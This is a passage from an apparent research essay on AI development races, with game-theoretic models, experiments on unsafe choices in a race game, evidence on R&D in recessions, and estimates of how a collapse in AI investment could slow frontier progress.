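A firm that thinks it is safer than its rival has an extra reason to hurry. If it estimates its own chance of success at 80% and its rival's at 70%, letting the rival go first adds an expected loss of 10. This equals the whole cost of deployment, so the firm would rather lead even if AGI were worth very little.

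Tan's result depends on assuming that holding back doesn't make a disaster less likely, because the rival will deploy AGI anyway. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* assumes instead that the risk depends only on the leader's AI, so a leader that pauses reduces the risk, at least until its rival catches up. A high enough risk can therefore stop the race in that model. Tan's assumption fits two developers that are both about to deploy better than it fits a leader whose rival is a year behind.

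Tan also compares payoffs only at the moment of deployment and never calculates the value of waiting. Neither of his thresholds includes the amount of uncertainty. His model explains why firms might rush despite the danger, but it can't be used to calculate how much uncertainty would make them wait again.

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that can each deploy an AI now, or test it first and deploy later. Early deployment shows everyone whether that firm's technology is safe, and if it is, the firm keeps more than half of the later market. A firm may hurry to get that share, or it may let its rival take the risk and learn from the result. As the technology becomes more likely to be unsafe, firms go from deploying too early to deploying too late, compared with the timing that would maximize their joint profits. At very high risk, neither firm deploys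 early, which is also the choice that maximizes their joint profits.

Here impatience can discourage rushing, because the reward for going first comes later. Suppose there is a 60% chance that both firms' technologies are safe and a 40% chance that both are unsafe, and that testing would reveal which. A firm that deploys early on its own earns 1 if the technology is safe and loses 2 if it isn't, an expected loss of 0.2. Going first also gives it 90% of the later market instead of half, which is worth an extra 0.24 on average. A firm that values both periods equally will therefore rush, but one that discounts the later gain enough will wait.

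If the later period counts half as much, the extra share is worth 0.12. The firm won't rush alone, because its expected loss would be 0.2. It will still rush if its rival does, because sharing the early market halves that loss to 0.1. Choi and colleagues call this fear of missing out. If the later period counts 40% as much, the extra share is worth less than 0.1 and neither firm rushes.

### Do people take more risks when they fall behind?

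In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the follower always races because it can catch up without adding to the danger, which comes only from the leader's AI. The more common worry is that falling behind will lead a developer to drop its safety precautions.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested this on people recruited online. Pairs of players acted as companies in a technology race. In each round they chose Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and immediately paid more. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player ahead at the end won a prize worth £2.

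A winner could then suffer a setback and lose all earnings from the race. The probability of a setback rose with how often the winner had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. The main analysis covers 2,888 choices by 338 players.

Neither of the effects the researchers had predicted appeared. Players chose Unsafe about 56% of the time whether the maximum risk was 60% or 90%, and their general willingness to gamble, measured in a separate task, didn't predict their choices. In the group with a 10% maximum risk, which the researchers added later, players chose Unsafe 64% of the time.

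The researchers then looked for other patterns, and the table shows how two features of the previous round predicted an Unsafe choice. A positive number means Unsafe became more likely, and p is the probability of a result at least this strong if there were no real effect.

| Statistical model | Rival chose Unsafe | One step further ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Simple model | 0.86 (p < 0.001) | 0.11 (p < 0.1) |
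| With interactions | 0.64 (p = 0.001) | −0.24 (p = 0.113) |
| With interactions and the player's first choice | 0.61 (p = 0.002) | −0.30 (p = 0.048) |
| Preregistered model | 0.28 (p = 0.057) | −0.29 (p = 0.064) |

The copying result is more robust. The odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high after a rival had chosen it (coefficient 0.61). The effect is positive in every model, but in the preregistered one it is smaller and just misses significance at the 5% level.

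The effect of falling behind, which gave the paper its title, is not robust. It is statistically significant at the 5% level in only one model, and it has the opposite sign in the simple model. In the models with interactions, the coefficient applies only to choices made after both players had chosen Safe. When a player had chosen Unsafe and the rival Safe, being further ahead made the player slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again.

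The rules may also have encouraged trailing players to take risks. Only winners could suffer a setback, so a player who expected to lose had little reason to be careful. A real developer that is behind can still cause a disaster. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the same game and found that the models reacted differently to rivals and to their own position. This is weak evidence about companies, but it suggests that the rules alone don't produce the human pattern.

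### A shock to every developer, or to one

Suppose a credit squeeze doubled every developer's discount rate. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, this favours racing if the hazard grows as AI gets further ahead of safety. In Gan's model, doubling the rate from 3% to 6% a year raises the hurdle only from 8.3% to 9.0%. But his results at other research shares imply that developers would raise their research share from 50% to a little over 75%. They would arrive in just under 16 months, and the chance of catastrophe would be slightly above 79%. The small rise in the hurdle has a large effect because, in that range, each month of delay removes nearly the same amount of danger whatever the research share.

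Neither model includes a cost for going faster, however. The model of Choi and colleagues has an expected cost today and a reward later, which is closer to the position of a company raising billions for its next data centre. Because OpenAI and Anthropic rely on outside capital, a credit squeeze would probably slow their race more than impatience would speed it up.

A fall in the value of AI companies might not change the incentive to race. If a crash halved both the winner's prize and what the losers get, developers in Gan's model would behave as before, because they respond only to the ratio between the two. In Tan's model, a very large fall could stop firms from deploying AGI by making even sole ownership worth less than it costs. A shock that raised only the winner's prize, such as a promise of exclusive government contracts, would make developers race harder in both models.

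The experiment gives little reason to expect that greater danger alone would restrain everyone. Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% made no visible difference, although the risk was to the player's own earnings, not to the world.

When a shock hits only one developer, the models give different predictions about how its rivals would respond. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a shock that sets back the follower widens the lead, but a wider lead never makes a racing leader pause. Pausing would let the follower catch up, and a leader that is further ahead has more profit to lose. Jensen and colleagues find that a very large cost advantage makes a leader safer, but that result doesn't apply in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, because profits in that model keep growing with capability. A shock to the leader could do more to encourage a pause, since a leader with a smaller lead has less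 profit to lose.

Gan calculated that if one of three developers cuts its research to 0.06%, the other two slow from 50% to 35% and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. That is 27% of the improvement the same limit would bring if it applied to all three developers. He was modeling voluntary restraint, but a developer that lost nearly all its research compute would have much the same effect. The rivals' response depends on the prize, and if it were smaller, they would speed up slightly in response to a modest cut by one developer.

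The experiment suggests that if a developer short of money started skipping safety tests, its rivals might copy it even if their own finances were sound. There is less reason to think that falling behind would itself make a developer reckless.

Losing a rival might make the remaining developers release systems more cautiously. In Tan's example, a firm that knew its rival couldn't deploy AGI for a long time would wait until AGI was worth 37.5 instead of 12.5. In the example based on Choi and colleagues, a firm without a rival would test first, because nobody could take its market in the meantime. Both examples are about when to release a finished system, while Fudenberg and Koh's model is about how fast to develop one. A leader whose rivals had collapsed might therefore test its models for longer before release and still develop the next ones just as fast.

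## Do companies do less research in recessions?

The models of racing include the assumption that a downturn leaves developers with less to spend on research. Economists who have studied other industries have found that companies usually do less research in recessions than they otherwise would. They still disagree about why, which matters for AI because the reason determines whether a developer with plenty of cash would cut back too.

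### Why research should rise in a slump

According to the opportunity-cost hypothesis, which economists trace to Joseph Schumpeter, companies should do more research in recessions because they give up fewer sales by doing it.

Suppose a software company has a team that can either work for customers or do a research project. Customer work would earn $300,000 in a boom but only $100,000 in a slump, and the salaries are the same either way. If the research would produce a discovery worth $400,000 at any time, it is worth $100,000 more than customer work in a boom and $300,000 more in a slump. The company should therefore save the project for the slump.

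This works only if people can switch between research and other work, and if research goes as well in bad times as in good. Both seem roughly true. About 40% of American research wages go to support staff, many of whom could do other jobs, and a given amount of research yields about as many patents in a recession as in a boom, according to Barlevy (2005), in *Why Don't Recessions Encourage More R&D Spending?*

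Yet research and development (R&D) is procyclical, meaning it grows faster in booms than in recessions. Barlevy compared American companies' R&D with the business cycle from 1954 to 2002. In almost every recession, their R&D spending or their employment of scientists and engineers fell or grew more slowly. The exception was the early 1980s, when R&D kept growing at its earlier rate. In later recessions, changes in R&D also matched the timing of the downturn less closely. Spending fell sharply in 2001, but growth in research jobs had started to weaken several years earlier.

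Other rich countries have the same pattern. *The Symmetry and Cyclicality of R&D Spending in Advanced Economies* (Sedgley, Burger and Tan, 2018) found that business R&D spending in 22 countries rose and fell with national output between 1982 and 2011. R&D spending grew by about 5% a year on average, twice as fast as output, so in a bad year it often grew more slowly rather than shrinking.

Companies do tend to retrain workers, upgrade machines and reorganize when demand is weak, as the hypothesis predicts. Any explanation for the fall in research therefore has to account for why research differs from these other investments.

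### Can't companies afford it?

Companies pay for research long before it earns anything. In a recession they have less cash, and lenders and investors become more cautious, so they may face a credit constraint, a limit on how much they can borrow or raise.

The best evidence for this explanation comes from *Credit Constraints and the Cyclicality of R&D Investment* (Aghion, Askenazy and colleagues, 2012), which followed 13,000 French firms from 1994 to 2004. Firms without credit constraints did more R&D in bad times, as the opportunity-cost hypothesis predicts. But the tighter a firm's constraints, the more its R&D rose and fell with the business cycle. This was true only in industries that depend heavily on outside finance or own few physical assets to offer lenders as security. The more constrained firms also cut R&D steeply in recessions without raising it as much in recoveries.

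A simplified version of Sedgley and colleagues' model shows how that imbalance can arise. Suppose a company wants to spend $100 million on research and can raise enough money to spend up to twice its retained earnings. With earnings of $50 million, it can spend exactly what it wants. If a recession cuts its earnings to $40 million, it can spend only $80 million. If a boom lifts them to $60 million, it could spend $120 million but still wants to spend only $100 million. A much poorer company would cut research in recessions and expand it in booms, while a much richer one would do neither.

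Sedgley and colleagues report that Ouyang (2011) also found an imbalance in industry-level data, with R&D responding most in recessions. In their own country-level data, however, R&D responded about equally to good and bad years, and it followed output even after they allowed for the supply of credit. Credit seemed to matter more in downturns, but mainly because of the 2008–09 recession. Large companies do most of a country's research and can usually borrow, so credit problems at smaller firms may hardly affect national totals.

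Barlevy tested the credit explanation more directly by looking at American public companies with at least $50 million in cash, or a net worth of at least $150 million, in 1996 dollars. Their average R&D growth fell in every recession, including those of the early 1980s, and followed national output more closely than R&D growth did among public companies as a whole. If lack of money were the whole problem, these companies should have done more research in recessions.

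This is good evidence that lack of cash isn't the only cause, but it doesn't rule out fear of running short of it. A company with $50 million may hold on to it in case the recession lasts. Barlevy also compared simple averages, without adjusting for the richer companies' industries.

Government loans to companies in a recession should restore their research if credit is the main problem. But if Barlevy is right, many companies would cut research even with money available.

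### Do companies wait for better times?

*On the Cyclicality of Research and Development* (Barlevy, 2007) proposes that companies do less research in recessions because they expect rivals to copy or improve on their discoveries. They therefore care mostly about profits in the first few years, which are higher in a boom.

Suppose rivals will copy the software company's discovery after two years, and until then the company earns $200,000 a year from it in a boom but only $40,000 a year in a slump. If the company makes the discovery at the start of a two-year slump, it earns $80,000, less than the $100,000 of customer work it gave up. If it waits for the boom, it earns $400,000 and gives up $300,000. So it waits, even though research costs three times as much in the boom. If rivals could never copy the discovery, the company would do the research in the slump, because it would still have the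 discovery to itself when the boom came.

Retraining and new machines differ from research because rivals gain little from them. They can cost as much as research, so if credit were the only obstacle, we would expect companies to cut them in recessions too.

The explanation depends on large swings in profits. In the basic model in Barlevy's *On the Timing of Innovation in Stochastic Schumpeterian Growth Models* (2004), companies delay research more than is best for society but still do more of it in slumps. Research rises in booms only after Barlevy adds fixed costs, which make profits fall faster than sales. Companies could also do research in a slump and keep the results secret until the boom, but he argues that they usually don't, since they apply for patents soon after making a discovery.

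Fabrizio and Tsolmon (2014), in *An Empirical Examination of the Procyclicality of R&D Investment and Innovation*, tested whether companies are more likely to wait for a boom when their products are easier to copy or become obsolete faster. They found that R&D spending was more procyclical in industries where products became obsolete faster, and that innovation was more procyclical in industries where patents and other legal protections were weak. Their R&D analysis used about 71,000 yearly observations of American manufacturers between 1975 and 2002.

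Much of the first finding did not hold up when other researchers checked the data. In *The cyclicality of R&D investment revisited*, van Ophem, van Giersbergen and colleagues (2018) found that Fabrizio and Tsolmon had entered zero where a company's R&D figure was missing. A company with a gap in its records therefore appeared to stop its research one year and resume it the next. Zeros made up 38% of the observations.

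Without the false zeros, R&D was still procyclical in about 88% of the observations, but the average effect was smaller. When an industry's output grew 10 percentage points more slowly, its companies' R&D grew 0.9 points more slowly, compared with 1.6 points in the original data. The difference between industries with fast and slow obsolescence shrank by almost three-quarters and was no longer statistically significant. The replication didn't cover the separate result about innovation and legal protection.

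Van Ophem and colleagues concluded that dependence on outside finance was the only company trait that still mattered. But this dependence made R&D more procyclical when they measured the cycle by an industry's output, and less procyclical when they used each company's own output. These results are too inconsistent to support the credit explanation.

They also applied Barlevy's statistical method to the same companies. The table shows how many percentage points lower R&D growth was when industry output growth was 10 points lower. Every row adjusts for each company's usual rate of R&D growth.

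| Also allowing for | Data with false zeros | Corrected data |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 2.4 | 3.6 |
| Changes common to all companies in a year | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| The company's finances | −0.3 (not significant) | 1.3 |
| Both | 0.2 (not significant) | 1.0 |

In the corrected data, accounting for companies' finances shrinks the effect by more than 60%. Money seems to explain much of the pattern but not all of it, although a company's finances also reflect how promising its business is. Accounting for changes common to all companies removes much of the effect of a national recession, so the second and fourth rows mostly compare industries that did better or worse in the same year.

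All the estimates are far below 10, so research falls much less than output. A manufacturer in a slump typically does less research than it otherwise would, but spends a larger share of its sales on research. Barlevy's own estimates were higher, between 2.1 and 9.2 points, depending on how he classified industries and measured output.

More recent work suggests that his explanation could matter more now than it did in those data. Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025), in *The Rising Returns to R&D*, examined American manufacturing from 1976 to 2018 and concluded that research must be going out of date faster and that rivalry over technology had risen sharply. They didn't test whether companies therefore do more of their research in booms.

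### What happens to start-ups?

Most of this evidence comes from established companies. Venture capital (VC) funds, which buy shares in young companies that may not earn a profit for years, support a different kind of research that is more sensitive to recessions.

*How Resilient is Venture-Backed Innovation?* (Howell, Lerner and colleagues, 2020) examined 2.68 million patents granted to American companies between 1976 and 2017. Venture-backed companies held only 3.6% of the patents, but theirs were 2.9 times as likely as the average patent to be among the most-cited 1%. In recessions their share of new patents fell by 5.6%, or about 0.2 percentage points, even after accounting for lower venture investment.

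The larger change was in the quality of patents from early-stage start-ups; patents from late-stage start-ups showed no decline. In normal times, early-stage start-ups' patents were about three times as likely as others to be among the most-cited 1%, but in recessions they were only about twice as likely. In recessions, their patents also drew on a narrower range of fields and less on academic science.

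The start-ups that obtained patents in recessions were less inventive than those that did so at other times, probably because investors had become more careful about which companies to back. Individual start-ups didn't become less inventive when a recession came. The number of early-stage deals fell by about 30% in recessions and the money invested in them by 39%, while the number of late-stage deals hardly changed. At the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, the weekly number of early-stage deals fell by 34%.

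Two results suggest that in recessions a shortage of funding matters more than a shortage of good ideas to invest in. Start-ups that had raised money in the six months before a recession, and so probably had cash to spare, showed no clear decline in the quality of their patents. Investment deals also fell about as much in biotechnology as in consumer goods, even though biotechnology products take years to reach customers and so should depend less on current demand.

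Investors also turned towards companies they had already backed. The share of deals led by an existing investor rose by 3.4 percentage points, or about 15%, in recessions. Funds find it harder to raise new money in a recession, and the companies they have backed find it harder to get money elsewhere, so even a fund with plenty of cash may save it for those companies.

In a later version of the paper, *Cycles, Clusters, and VC-Backed Innovation*, Howell and colleagues trace the pattern to early-stage investment in start-up hubs. In downturns, investors there switch from the more inventive companies they back in booms to ones closer to profitability.

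Manso, Balsmeier and Fleming (2019), cited by Howell and colleagues, found that in recessions public companies shift towards exploratory work that pays off later. So even if a recession reduces the amount of research at a large, established company, it could make the remaining research more ambitious.

### Does a boom fund bad companies or risky ones?

If investors fund many bad companies in a boom, a downturn might do little harm to innovation. *Investment cycles and startup innovation* (Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2013) tested this on 12,285 American start-ups that first received venture capital between 1985 and 2004, and followed them through 2010.

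Start-ups were more likely to go bankrupt if they were first funded in a busy quarter. Their chance of bankruptcy was 35% when the number of start-ups getting their first funding that quarter was at the 75th percentile, compared with 20% when it was at the 25th. But among the start-ups that reached the stock market, being first funded in a quarter at the 75th percentile rather than the 25th went with a first-day value about $54 million higher. Those first funded in busier quarters also had more patents, and other inventors cited those patents more often.

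Investors seem to take more risks in booms, because the companies they fund then fail more often but also have bigger successes. If they were just funding worse companies, failures should rise without the bigger successes. An influx of inexperienced investors can't explain the whole result, because the same investors changed what they funded. The bigger successes came mainly from experienced investors.

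Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf also tried to separate the effect of money from that of good opportunities. They used fundraising one to two years earlier by buyout funds, which purchase mature companies. Pension funds and university endowments often invest in buyout and venture funds together, so a good period for buyout funds also brings money to venture funds, whether or not there are promising start-ups. Extra venture money of this kind still led to riskier investments. This result assumes that buyout fundraising has no other connection to how risky start-ups will be two years later, which is plausible but impossible to prove.

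In a theoretical paper, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf explain why the availability of funding might matter so much for unusual ideas. Suppose an experiment costs $5 million and has a one-in-five chance of showing that a technology will work. If it succeeds, developing the technology will cost $45 million and bring in $100 million. An investor who can stop after a failed experiment expects to spend $14 million and earn $20 million. In a downturn, the investor may worry that nobody will provide the $45 million later, and protect the company by giving it all $50 million at the start. If the investor can't get the money back after a failed experiment, the project costs $50 million for the same expected $20 million, and isn't worth funding. A safer project loses less from being fully funded at the start, because the investor would rarely have wanted to stop it.

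Some of the research capacity a boom creates doesn't last. Bai (2025), in *Venture Capital Cycles and the Startup Labor Market*, found that a surge in local venture capital led start-ups to hire more people, but those jobs ended sooner. People who took them were more likely to leave venture-backed companies altogether within two years, and scientists and engineers were promoted more slowly.

### Where did inventors go in the Great Depression?

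The recessions in these studies were mild compared with the Great Depression of the 1930s, when a third of American banks suspended business and output fell by about a quarter. The banking crisis was much worse in some places than in others, so economists can compare inventors in the harder-hit places with inventors elsewhere.

Babina, Bernstein and Mezzanotti (2022), in *Financial Disruptions and the Organization of Innovation*, studied a century of patents. In areas hit harder by financial disruption, inventors working outside companies produced far fewer patents, and the decline lasted. The researchers attribute most of it to the loss of finance. The decline was largest among young and inexperienced inventors, and low-quality patents fell more than good ones. Large firms produced more innovations, especially through young and inexperienced inventors.

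An earlier version of the study by Babina and colleagues found that many of the independent inventors had joined companies, where they produced more influential patents over the long run. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Columbia Business School suggested that Silicon Valley inventors who couldn't raise capital might likewise join Google, Apple or Amazon.

The banking crisis also hurt innovation at companies. Nanda and Nicholas (2014), in *Did Bank Distress Stifle Innovation During the Great Depression?*, found that R&D firms in areas with more bank distress produced fewer and less important patents, particularly in industries that needed a lot of capital. National innovation held up because many research firms were in less affected places or needed less capital.

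These findings are compatible if the largest firms could raise money without local banks, while others that needed expensive equipment could not. For AI, how much capital a company needs may matter more than its size.

### Which findings apply to AI developers?

The evidence on credit constraints fits OpenAI and Anthropic best, because they rely on outside capital. They are well past the early stage, when start-ups suffer most, and their investors have a lot to protect. But although Howell and colleagues found that the number of late-stage deals held steady, they estimated a large fall in the amount of late-stage money, with too little precision to distinguish it from no change. The amount matters more to a company that trains frontier models, and investors can rescue a start-up that needs $20 million more easily than one that needs $20 billion.

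The findings about early-stage start-ups apply better to companies that might join the race. A downturn could keep new developers with unusual ideas from getting started, even if every existing developer survived it.

Alphabet and Meta are more like Barlevy's cash-rich companies, which cut research even though they had the money to continue it. If Alphabet and Meta behaved like the manufacturers in the replication, their research spending would fall much less than their sales. That is a rough guide at best, because the replication's data end in 2002 and exclude much of what AI developers spend, including data centre purchases, which companies record as capital investment rather than R&D.

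Barlevy's reason for delaying research until a recession ends applies only partly to AI. Rivals copy AI methods quickly and models stay competitive for only months, which should make developers prefer to do research when customers are spending. But in his model, everyone can start on the next discovery as soon as somebody makes the previous one, so a company that stops research in a recession does not fall behind. An AI developer that stopped would fall behind to the extent that its rivals kept their methods secret, and fear of this would make it less willing to wait.

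The AI industry may also grow and shrink at different times from the rest of the economy. In a mild recession, spending on AI might keep growing, particularly if companies used AI to save on wages. AI investment could also collapse while the rest of the economy did well.

The largest difference is that AI research depends on chips as well as people. The same chips can often serve customers one day and run experiments the next. If customers used AI less in a slump, a developer could give the idle chips to its researchers without losing much revenue. A developer that rents chips under a long contract could do this too, as long as it could keep paying. The opportunity-cost hypothesis may therefore fit AI better than it fits most industries.

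However, developers have to buy new chips. Barlevy notes that Aghion and Saint-Paul (1998) found that, in theory, research falls in recessions when it uses purchased goods instead of the company's own workers. A recession could therefore lead developers to run more experiments on the chips they have while ordering fewer for later. Progress might then not slow until a year or two after money became scarce.

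## How much would a collapse in AI investment slow the frontier?

A collapse in AI investment would probably do little to slow the frontier for the first six months or so, because developers would still have their installed chips and keep receiving those they had already ordered. If money stayed scarce for two years or more, progress could slow a great deal. Researchers disagree about how much, mainly because they disagree about whether AI can keep improving without more compute.

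### Who has to keep raising money?

OpenAI depends most on investors. Its revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, almost triple that of a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). But Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*, put its operating loss for the quarter at $10.9 billion, up from $10.1 billion in the previous one. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) describes the $10.9 billion as an adjusted figure. Such figures usually leave out costs such as shares given to employees, so the full loss may be larger.

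At that rate, the $11 billion OpenAI raised in November would cover about three months of losses. OpenAI has put off any stock market listing until 2027. It has agreed to more than $1 trillion of deals with chipmakers and cloud companies, including $300 billion with Oracle and $250 billion with Microsoft, according to Myers West's 2026 testimony to a US Senate committee, *AI and the American Dream*.

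Anthropic is in a stronger position. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reported revenue of $17 billion and an operating loss of $567 million, which Anthropic blamed mainly on expensive short-term compute. At the end of September it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit. Its November share sale was worth about another $81 billion (Associated Press, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, 2026).

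Anthropic could therefore cope with closed capital markets for some time if its customers kept paying. It has committed to $895.4 billion of future spending, mostly on compute. About $213.8 billion of that carries conditions or termination rights, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026), and some payments run until 2045. The other $682 billion equals about ten years of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate.

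Customers have promised Anthropic far less. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, found that about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of the year came from businesses that pay by usage. Many customers can cut back or leave with little or no notice. In the same period, Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on compute and infrastructure for research and $2.4 billion on serving customers. If sales fell sharply, research compute would be the obvious place to cut spending where contracts allowed.

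The large technology companies have more choice. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expected to spend about $700 billion on capital investment in 2026, according to Myers West. In the first quarter they spent $131 billion on data centres, 71% more than a year earlier.

It is hard to establish how much of this money is borrowed. Myers West cites a Morgan Stanley projection that big technology companies will spend nearly $3 trillion through 2028 and generate only half of that in cash, leaving about half to come from lenders, investors or savings. Morgan Stanley also expects AI companies worldwide to issue more than $500 billion of debt in 2026, but that includes many borrowers besides the four giants, so dividing it by their $700 billion would exaggerate how much they borrow. However, some of the giants' projects borrow through separate legal entities, whose debts don't appear in the giants'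 own accounts.

In mid-2025, five large technology companies were putting 60% of their cash from operations into capital spending, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *When it all comes crashing down*. Alphabet's capital spending has since exceeded its cash from operations. Alphabet could stop borrowing by building less and would still have a profitable business, whereas OpenAI would have to shrink its existing operations.

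### Is there a bubble to burst?

A bubble is a rise in prices beyond what future earnings can justify. Gary Gensler, a former head of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, believes AI is "already a bubble" (quoted in Landymore, 2026, *Economists Are Hyperventilating Over the AI Bubble*). He argues that heavy investment in a new technology has always reached a plateau and then fallen. Some estimates now put spending on AI infrastructure at $800 billion a year.

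Demand may be growing more slowly. Blodget (2026), in *Anthropic's growth just flattened (really)*, calculated that Anthropic's monthly sales barely grew between July and September. Landymore reports that some business customers, shocked by their bills, have set spending limits or moved part of their work to cheaper Chinese models.

Sceptics also worry about circular deals, in which AI companies invest in their own customers. For example, the chipmaker Nvidia agreed to invest $100 billion in OpenAI, while OpenAI planned to buy Nvidia's chips. If OpenAI's revenue falls short of expectations, Nvidia could lose both the value of its investment and a large customer.

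The best argument against a bubble is how quickly revenue has grown. In 2025 the investor Harris Kupperman estimated that the industry would need $160 billion a year for at least a decade to break even on that year's investment alone. He then raised the figure to $320 billion because AI data centres go out of date quickly. Transformer's *What happens when the AI bubble bursts?* put even the lower figure at more than ten times the industry's revenue. A year later, OpenAI and Anthropic alone were earning $27 billion a quarter, or $108 billion a year. But companies have invested much more in 2026 than in 2025, and future revenue has to pay for that too.

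The investment research firm PitchBook (2026) estimated that to justify a $965 billion valuation, Anthropic would need $345 billion to $450 billion of revenue in 2030 and would have to keep 40% to 50% of it after the direct costs of providing its services. PitchBook put that share at about 44% in the second quarter and narrowly sided with the optimists. Revenue would have to grow by 50% to 60% a year from its third-quarter rate, which is slow by Anthropic's recent standards. The stock market has since valued the company at about $1.5 trillion or more, which would take faster growth to justify.

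Investors haven't settled on a price for Anthropic. Its shares fell 12% in one day soon after the listing, but by December 4 they were about 45% above the offer price, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026).

Both sides could be right, because AI could turn out to be very valuable even if investors paid too much, too early. Slower revenue growth than lenders assumed might be enough to cause a crash.

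A collapse in AI investment could also set off a general financial crisis. *Brace for Impact*, a report by the Open Markets Institute with the campaign group Americans for Financial Reform, describes weaknesses in the financial system that could let this happen, and steps policymakers could take to limit the damage. A general crisis would hurt the richest developers more than a fall in AI shares alone, because it would also reduce the advertising revenue that pays for research at Google and Meta.

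### From share prices to training runs

Share prices would fall first. In October 2026 Google lost half a trillion dollars of market value in a day, after its search advertising grew more slowly than investors expected. New funding would become scarce over the following weeks and months, and companies that had borrowed to build would be hurt first. Blodget reported that shares in CoreWeave and similar companies, which borrow to buy chips and rent them out, were already collapsing in October as interest rates rose.

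Some compute could change hands within months. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, reports that Anthropic rents capacity from SpaceX for $1.25 billion a month under a contract that either side can cancel on 90 days' notice. If Anthropic cancelled, it would save $15 billion a year but lose the chips, which SpaceX could then use for its own models.

Purchases take longer to stop. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that companies wait about half a year for large orders of chips, one to two years for an ordinary data centre, and up to three years for the largest sites and their power plants. Upgrading a chip factory takes about two years, and building a new one takes four or five.

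These are delays in building capacity, but they also give a rough idea of how long capacity would keep arriving after companies stopped ordering it, which is how the table uses them. The delays for funding and training runs are guesses.

| What happens | Likely delay after the crash |
|---|---|
| Share prices fall | Hours or days |
| Developers struggle to raise money | Weeks to months |
| Short-notice compute contracts end | About 3 months |
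| Chips already on order stop arriving | About 6 months |
| Builders finish the data centres under way | 1 to 3 years |
| Chip factories finish expanding | 2 to 5 years |
| Training runs stop getting larger | 6 months to 2 years |

The later delays depend on companies finishing what they have started. Alphabet probably would, since a half-built data centre earns nothing and completing it costs less than starting another. A heavily indebted builder might have to stop work immediately. Customers might also cancel chip orders, although companies that still have money could buy those chips.

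If AI investment collapsed, a developer could still finish training its next model on the chips it already had. The collapse would first affect the model after that, which would normally have used a much larger cluster. In an exchange on the blog of Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI forecasts, one participant argued that past investment has already "baked in" much of the growth in compute, so a cut today might not take effect for a couple of years. This convinced the other participant that lower investment and weaker models were less likely to reinforce each other enough to slow AI much, since new advances could attract investors back before chips ran short.

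### What the telecom bust left behind

People who think a technology can thrive after its investors lose their money usually cite the collapse of the telecommunications industry after 2000. In the late 1990s, internet traffic was doubling each year, as the mathematician Andrew Odlyzko noticed at the time. But almost everyone in the industry believed it was growing about tenfold a year, and companies raced to lay fibre-optic cable to carry it.

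That error compounds quickly. A network built for two years of tenfold annual growth can carry 100 times the original traffic, but if traffic only doubles each year, it reaches four times the original and the network is 96% idle. Over three years, the same error would leave a network more than 99% idle. Companies didn't build exactly to the forecast, but this shows how so much cable could go unused while the technology was booming. Several cable companies went bankrupt, and those that survived lost at least 90% of their peak value. Newcomers then bought fibre at bargain prices, and the internet kept growing.

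Unlike the cable companies, which had far more capacity than they could sell, Anthropic is paying extra for short-term compute because it can't get enough. If share prices crashed but customers stayed, few idle chips would be available for anyone to pick up cheaply. A fall in demand would free chips for research, but it would also cut the revenue that pays for electricity and researchers.

Chips also wear out or become obsolete much sooner than fibre-optic cables, which lasted for decades. AI data centres may have a useful life of only three to five years, according to Shane Greenstein, a Harvard economist interviewed by Transformer. But a developer that stopped buying chips would lose its compute slowly at first, because most of its chips would be new. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's stock of compute has been growing 2.2-fold each year. If chips last four years, about 80% of such a stock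 would still be working two years after the last purchase, a little over half after three years, and none after four.

Greenstein thinks many of these data centres would become stranded assets, because they are in remote places with cheap power and their chips are poor at ordinary computing. A reader of the Transformer article disagreed about location, pointing out that a signal can cross the United States and back in under a tenth of a second, while ChatGPT took about half a second to start answering. Neither problem matters much for frontier research, which many of the sites were built for.

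If AI investment collapsed, existing tech giants would probably buy the discounted compute. Mihir Kshirsagar, a technology policy specialist at Princeton, argues that three-year-old chips at "firesale prices" wouldn't help newcomers challenge companies that can afford the latest hardware. Transformer suggests that a wealthy company determined to build AGI could buy compute for a fraction of its cost and might even speed up its own research.

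Chinese developers might also keep going. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society, quoted in the Bulletin, argues that China is less exposed because its policy favours using AI in factories and public services over building frontier models for their own sake. Chatham House's *How an AI bubble bursting could erode US tech dominance* (2025) suggests that China could benefit in the long term. This is a reason to expect a smaller gap between the countries, but not faster progress at the frontier, because Chinese developers have learned much from American releases and would have less to learn if those slowed.

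So the telecom bust supports only part of the optimistic case. Equipment can stay useful after the companies that own it fail, but the telecom companies had also left enough unused cable in the ground for the internet to grow for years. AI developers have been using almost all the computing equipment they buy, and each new generation of models has needed more of it.

### What slower compute growth does to the timetable

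The model in Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, makes it possible to put rough numbers on this. It covers the same 18-month period as his earlier paper, ending when AI surpasses human experts in every field. Capability, F, rises from 0 to 1 during the period, at a speed of

φ(F)·(xK)^ε

K is the developer's compute, and φ(F) is how productive research is at each level of capability. As before, x is the share of compute that goes to capability research and ε is 0.5, so speed rises with the square root of compute.

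Because φ depends only on capability, getting from 0 to 1 always takes the same total amount of research. If compute doubles every six months, research speed at a given capability doubles every 12 months, and the period lasts 18 months. The total research, measured in months of work at the starting level of compute, is then

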